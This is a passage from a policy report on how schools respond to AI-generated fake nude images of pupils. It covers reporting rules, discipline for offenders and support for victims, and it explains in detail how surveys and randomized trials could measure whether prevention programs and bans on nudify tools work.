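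Kristin Woelfel, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Banerji that a policy should define a deepfake, state the consequences, name the adults who take reports, offer victims support, and make outside help, such as image-removal services, easy to find. One Illinois principal, Daniel Krause, added the term to his school's rules so that nobody could argue that cyberbullying excludes deepfakes. Another principal left her wording alone because she thought it already covered them. Either can work, but naming the adults matters more than defining the term, because a pupil who has just seen an image needs to know whom to tell.

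Teachers also need to be told, as Krause tells his staff, to pass the report on without looking at the image. At Buffalo Grove High School, also in Illinois, a single associate principal receives these reports so that someone can act quickly. An hour of training for the 60 or so teachers in a school of 1,000 pupils would take about 60 staff hours. That makes the training by far the cheapest measure in this field, and the lessons and bystander training depend on it.

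A school also has to decide in advance whether to tell the authorities. Most American states require school staff to report suspected sexual abuse of a child. But Pfefferkorn explains that many of these laws define such abuse as using a child to make abuse images, and a nudify tool needs only a photo, so staff may not know whether they have to report it. She wants states to clarify the law. Until they do, a district can require its staff to report every case. A school that calls the police still has duties under Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in schools. Laird and colleagues suggest that victims should also be able to ask for a change of schedule, which would have helped the Westfield girls who had to sit in class with the boys.

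### How to treat the boys

American schools often severely punish students who share sexual deepfakes. Among teachers who knew of such a deepfake at their school, 71% said the school had referred a student who shared one to the police, expelled them or suspended them for more than three days. Only 29% mentioned counseling. About one student in ten said their school had provided resources to help victims contact the police, get images removed or find counseling. The teachers' and students' answers aren't directly comparable, because many of the students attend schools with no known case, so the gap between punishment and victim support is probably smaller than it looks.

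Police referral was the most common of the severe responses, at 38%, but Pfefferkorn found that criminal charges against minors appeared rare. Both can be true because the police may decline to pursue a case, and she finished her interviews in early 2025, before many of the newest state laws.

She is skeptical of prosecuting children and recommends counseling and education in most cases. Some legislators and staff who worked on the new laws admitted to her that they had not really had child offenders in mind. The people she interviewed disagreed, and some rejected the idea that these were just kids making bad decisions. Many students would agree with them. In the 2024 survey, 42% did not think jail was too harsh for a student who shares a sexual deepfake, while only 17% of parents approved of involving the police for a first offense.

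Severe penalties deter only pupils who expect to be caught, and just 34% of students agreed that their school did a good job of catching those responsible. Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of punishment deters more than its harshness, so a district would probably gain more from catching twice as many deepfake makers than from doubling the length of their suspensions. Very harsh penalties may even reduce reporting if bystanders don't want to get a friend arrested, though no study has tested this for deepfakes.

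The distinction between impulsive and determined makers also helps in choosing a penalty. A short suspension, counseling and a clear warning are probably enough for a boy who made one image and admits it. A boy who has made dozens, threatened someone or started again after a warning should be reported to the police and perhaps moved to a different school, mainly to protect the girls. Staff can't always tell on the first day which kind a boy is, so they should ask the police to look for other victims before deciding.

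Punishing boys who make fake nudes of classmates does not by itself help the victims. Two mothers in Union County, North Carolina, told the local news site Focal News that classmates had made nudes of their daughters, aged 13 and 14, from a softball photo. The boys face juvenile charges, but the families say the response of the school and community has left the girls isolated (*Union County Mothers Speak Out After AI-Generated Nude Images of Their Daughters*, 2026).

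After a suspension, victim and offender may have to share a classroom again. Banerji reported that Jeff Wardle, the principal of Buffalo Grove, holds what he calls reentry meetings, where the pupils talk to each other before they return to the same schedule. These meetings may help a boy understand what he did, but a victim of a sexual offense should be free to refuse. A school that offers one should first ask her privately, with a parent present, whether she would rather he moved to another class.

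## Testing whether the mix works

A district or ministry can test whether a school program reduces sexual deepfakes by surveying pupils anonymously and comparing schools that start the program early with schools that start it later. This comparison needs many schools, about 138 to detect a realistic effect on the number of pupils who make deepfakes and about 508 to detect one on the number of victims. No registered trial appears to measure either outcome. Tool restrictions reach every school in a state at once, so testing them means comparing states or countries whose laws start at different times.

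### Choosing what to count

Schools already record the incidents that pupils report, but that number can rise even when a program is working, because a good program encourages pupils to report. Suppose 40 pupils in a school of 1,000 are victims and 13% of them tell a member of staff, which is the share of teenagers who told Common Sense Media that they would be comfortable doing so. The school gets about five reports. If a program then cuts the number of victims to 32 and persuades 25% of them to come forward, the school gets eight reports, even though the number of victims has fallen by a fifth. Reports can also fall without any drop in abuse, because a school that handles one case badly may hear of fewer cases the next year.

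An anonymous survey avoids this problem by asking every pupil, including victims who told nobody. The school should still count reports, because comparing them with the survey shows whether pupils trust the staff. ISRCTN's *Evaluation of Equally Safe At School (ESAS)* (2023), the public register entry for a trial of a Scottish program against gender-based violence, lists pupils' own experience of sexual harassment as the main outcome and their confidence in reporting it as a separate one.

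The survey should ask about both making images and being a victim. Makers have a reason to lie, and a lesson about the law gives them a stronger one, so a drop in the number who admit making an image could partly be concealment. Victims don't have that reason, so a drop in their number is more convincing, but detecting it requires a much bigger trial because the expected effect is smaller.

### Asking minors about these images

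Wording matters a great deal, as the surveys compared earlier show. A district could adapt Thorn's question: "Since September, have you used an app or website to make a realistic nude picture of someone else you know?" Separate questions should cover pictures pupils made of themselves, received, or passed on. None of the questions should name a tool. When Common Sense Media surveyed teenagers, it left the legal term "child sexual abuse material" out of its definition of AI-generated sexual content, tested the survey on a small group first, and included trick questions to catch inattentive respondents.

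Parents can usually decide whether their children are surveyed. In the United States, the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment requires written parental consent for compulsory surveys that use federal education money and ask about sexual or illegal behavior, and it generally lets parents opt their children out of others. Some states have stricter rules.

The form of consent affects who answers. *The London Sexual Violence programme to improve attitudes towards harmful behaviours* (Humphrey, Deakin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which pupils take part unless their parents object. The researchers expect to lose only about 5% of pupils at this stage, including those who change schools. The Australian pilot trial mentioned above, which covers image-based abuse, requires written consent from both parent and pupil, and its planners expect only about 12 pupils per school to finish. As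 in Steel's survey, the families who agree may also differ from those who don't.

The duty to protect a child who discloses abuse can also limit what researchers ask. Humphrey and colleagues considered asking pupils whether they had committed or suffered abuse, but decided against it, partly because a disclosure of sexual assault, for example, would oblige them to follow safeguarding procedures. Their survey uses individual passwords that link answers to school records, so they could trace a disclosure to a particular child.

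With an anonymous survey, nobody learns which child gave an answer, so there is usually no one to report. A district should still check this with a lawyer first, because the rules vary by state. It should leave out free-text boxes, where a pupil might name someone, and withhold results for very small groups. Teachers should not read pupils' screens. Nobody should ask pupils to show or upload an image, which could itself be illegal. The last page should say where to get help, because the school will have no way to follow up with a pupil in distress.

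Anonymity prevents researchers from following the same pupil from one year to the next, but they don't need to if they compare results for whole schools. Hamilton, Lewis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating a whole-school approach to addressing gender-based violence in Scottish secondary schools*, plan to do this by surveying the same three year groups each time, even though many of the pupils in them will have changed.

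### Measuring first, then drawing lots

Schools differ before any program begins, so the first survey has to come before the lessons. Hamilton and colleagues also wait until a school has finished this survey before they tell it whether it will start now or in 12 months, so that knowing its start date can't influence the answers. They calculate that the early survey would also raise the trial's chance of detecting the expected effect from 84% to at least 90% if schools' rates before and after were even modestly correlated. The gain would be smaller for deepfakes, because so few pupils make them that chance alone could change the number of makers in a sample of 100 from eight one year to five the next.

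A district that can afford to train only half its schools in the first year can choose them by lottery. The other schools get the program a year later and serve as a comparison group until then.

Delaying the start for half the schools has drawbacks. Once those schools begin, nobody can measure what a second year of the program adds. Governments can also change what the comparison schools do. After the Scottish trial began, the Scottish government set an aim that all secondary schools engage with the program. All English schools now have to cover deepfakes, so an English trial can compare a new program only with ordinary teaching.

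### How many schools it takes

Two conventions set the size of a trial. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of seeing an effect when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If *p* is the share of pupils who have made an image in the comparison schools and *q* the share in the program schools, the number of pupils each group needs is about

7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

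The 7.85 comes from the two conventions: it is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. For a fall from 8% to 5.9%, the effect estimated above for a program that works as well against deepfakes as against cyberbullying, the steps are:

1. Add the two products: 0.08 × 0.92 + 0.059 × 0.941 = 0.129.
2. Square the difference: 0.021² = 0.000441.
3. Divide the first by the second and multiply by 7.85, which gives about 2,300 pupils per group.
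4. Adjust for the fact that pupils in the same school resemble each other. With 100 pupils surveyed per school and a within-school correlation of 0.02, multiply by 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98. That gives about 6,850 pupils, or 69 schools, per group.

The adjustment in step 4 matters because even a small correlation can triple the required size of the trial. A correlation of 0.02, which has this effect here, means that differences between schools account for 2% of the variation between pupils.

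| Outcome | Fall to detect | Pupils per group if independent | Pupils per group in practice | Schools per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers, full effect of a cyberbullying program | 8% to 5.9% | 2,300 | 6,850 | 69 |
| Makers, half that effect | 8% to 6.9% | 8,900 | 26,600 | 267 |
| Makers, starting from Thorn's lower estimate | 2% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 32,200 | 322 |
| Victims, full effect | 4% to 3.2% | 8,500 | 25,400 | 254 |

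Surveying more pupils in each school helps only a little. In the first row, surveying 1,000 pupils per school instead of 100 lowers the number of schools needed from 69 to 49, and no number of pupils can bring it below 46. Spreading the 100 pupils across many classes is better. *Development and evaluation of a school-based bullying prevention program (Bullying&You)* assumes a correlation of 0.057 between pupils in the same class but only 0.011 between pupils in different classes of the same school.

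The 0.02 is an assumption, since nobody has measured the correlation for sexual deepfakes. Bowes and colleagues used the same value to plan the largest British trial of KiVa, while the Scottish team uses 0.025 and the London team 0.05. With 0.05, the trial in the first row would need 137 schools per group.

Victims may be more clustered than this. *Patterns of intra-cluster correlation coefficients in school-based cluster randomised controlled trials* advises planners to consider whether an outcome reflects an experience that pupils in a school share. One boy can make images of dozens of girls at his school, as the Pennsylvania lawsuit alleges. Such cases would put many victims in a few schools and none in most. The 254 schools per group should therefore be treated as a minimum.

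Trials of ordinary bullying are smaller because bullying is more common. Bowes and colleagues needed 116 schools for a 90% chance of detecting a fall in the share of pupils bullied from 18% to 14%. Hamilton and colleagues need only 36 because they expect 35% of pupils to report recent sexual harassment and aim to detect a fall of eight percentage points.

A deepfake trial could be smaller if it asked about something more common, such as being shown a fake nude of someone the pupil knows. About one teenager in ten has seen AI-generated sexual content showing themselves or someone they know. Detecting a fall from 10% to 7.5% would need only 60 schools per group if the correlation between pupils in the same school were 0.02. But one image can reach half a school, so the correlation is probably much higher. At 0.1, the trial would need 219 schools per group.

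### What a single district can learn

Suppose a district with 20 high schools runs a program in ten of them and surveys 100 pupils in each school. The district would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the program cut the share of pupils who are makers from 8% to about 3%, or the share who are victims from 4% to below 1%. No school program has come close to reductions that large.

If the program cut the share of makers from 8% to 5.9%, the district would have only about a one-in-five chance of a statistically significant result, so it would probably conclude that a useful program had failed. The result would be significant only if the survey showed a fall of at least 3.8 points, nearly twice the true fall of 2.1. A single-district study can therefore miss a real effect or exaggerate it, and districts should be suspicious of any vendor whose evidence comes from one.

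A district can still measure effects that should be large. If the share of pupils who know which adult to tell rises from 30% to 60%, a survey in a few schools will show it. The district can also record how many lessons teachers gave and how quickly staff acted on each report. These figures can show that a program was never really carried out, though they can't prove that fewer pupils are making images.

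Measuring makers or victims requires districts to pool their results, which works only if they ask the same questions. Recruiting enough schools is hard. In four earlier English trials listed by Humphrey and colleagues, 8% to 20% of the schools approached took part. At those rates, a trial measuring victims would have to approach about 2,500 to 6,400 schools. An education ministry that plans to fund a program everywhere could avoid this recruitment problem by choosing at random which schools start first.

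### Setting a date to judge

Before the program starts, the district should write down when it will judge the results and what it will do for each possible result. One full school year is a sensible minimum, and both the London and the Scottish researchers compare their schools after 12 months. Checking more often and stopping at the first good result is a mistake, because testing five times during a trial, each time at the 5% level, gives about a 14% chance of finding an effect that isn't there.

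A district should check early whether schools are receiving the full program. In the London trial, Humphrey and colleagues will stop after the first wave if fewer than half the schools do, because the trial would no longer be testing the program. They will also stop if they recruit fewer than 24 schools in that wave.

### Testing restrictions when laws start at different times

Researchers can't test the removal of an app by randomly assigning schools, because the app disappears for every pupil. But laws start on different dates in different places, and the studies of American age-check laws used those differences to measure changes in adults' searches and viewing. Researchers could study Minnesota's ban on nudify tools the same way, although no one appears to have published such a study that surveys children.

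Suppose the share of teenagers who made an image in the past year falls from 8% to 6% in Minnesota, and from 8% to 7.5% in states without a ban. The estimated effect of the ban is the difference between the two falls, 1.5 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if the shares would have changed by similar amounts without the ban, which researchers can partly check by surveying teenagers for several years before each law.

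As more states pass bans, it becomes easier to miscalculate their effect. Suppose the share of makers falls by one point each year after a ban, and one state's ban starts two years before another's. In the year after the later ban, both states fall by a point, so using the earlier state as the comparison would make the later ban appear to have no effect. Comparing each state with a new ban only to states that don't yet have one avoids this error.

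Surveying teenagers would avoid the weaknesses of web traffic described above, but it again takes a large sample. Detecting a fall from 8% to 5.9% while the rate in comparison states stays steady takes about 4,900 teenagers in each of four groups: states with and without the ban, before and after it. Common Sense Media's national survey of 1,314 teenagers would include only about 22 from Minnesota if the sample matched the population. To get useful answers, a large state survey that already runs every year or two would need to add a few questions.

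Spillovers between states could hide a ban's effect. If Apple removed an app nationwide because of Minnesota's law, teenagers in the comparison states would lose it too, and the ban would look less effective than it was. The EU's ban began everywhere on the same day, so researchers can't compare early and late adopters, but they could compare countries by when enforcement begins.

A much smaller survey could measure the share of blocked pupils who switch to another tool, the most important number in the model above. It would ask pupils whether they had tried to use a nudify tool and found it gone or blocked, and what they did next. About 100 blocked pupils would be enough to estimate the share to within ten percentage points. Finding that many would take about 1,700 respondents if 8% of teenagers are would-be makers and restrictions block 70% of them, or about 6,900 if only 2% are would-be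 makers.

### Trials under way

The running trial closest to the subject is in London. Brook, a sexual health charity, will give pupils aged 13 and 14 four sessions of up to an hour, including one on sexual images made by young people. The plan is for 64 schools and 12,800 pupils, with the first random assignment due in December 2026 and the final report in early 2029. The main outcome is a 48-question scale of attitudes toward abuse in relationships, online and offline. Humphrey and colleagues rejected abuse itself as an outcome because of the safeguarding problem and because it is too rare to measure without a massive sample. They propose to check police records later to see whether fewer of the pupils committed or suffered relevant crimes by age 25.

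Even with an added question about making deepfakes, the London trial would probably be too small to reliably detect a modest fall in the behavior. With 30 schools per group and 150 pupils per school, it would have about an even chance of detecting a fall from 8% to 5.9%, assuming a correlation of 0.02 between pupils in the same school. Still, the question would be cheap to add to a separate anonymous survey, and there is time to add it before the second wave of schools starts its first survey in September 2027.

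Some other trials measure behavior but not deepfakes specifically. In Norway, *Stop Sexual Harassment* is designed to measure both victimization and perpetration, using schools on a waiting list as the comparison. Pupils in the Scottish trial are also asked about both, and its register entry listed a completion date of September 2026 but no results. Results from the Australian pilot are expected in late 2027, but it does not measure behavior, because that would need a much larger sample.

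The only experiments aimed directly at sexual deepfakes seem to have taken place outside schools. University College Cork's *World first tool reduces harmful engagement with AI generated explicit images* (2026) describes the launch of a free ten-minute online exercise developed by its researchers. The exercise uses three short stories to build empathy for victims and correct myths, such as the belief that a fake can't hurt anyone. *Deepfake/Real Harms* reports three experiments with 1,628 people. The exercise weakened belief in the myths and partly reduced people's intentions to watch, share or create sexual deepfakes. The effect on intentions to watch persisted at follow-ups between a week and a month later. However, research on sexual violence programs shows that intentions are a weak guide to behavior. The Cork researchers recommend testing adapted versions with schoolchildren.

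Such a test could be easier to run than a trial of a whole-school program. Because each pupil does the exercise alone on a screen, a school could assign pupils individually, which largely removes the need for a larger sample to account for clustering. About 4,600 pupils in a few large high schools would then be enough to detect a fall in makers from 8% to 5.9% of pupils. A fall that large is optimistic for ten minutes of reading, and pupils who discuss the stories would blur the comparison. But this is the only kind of trial that a single large district could run by itself.
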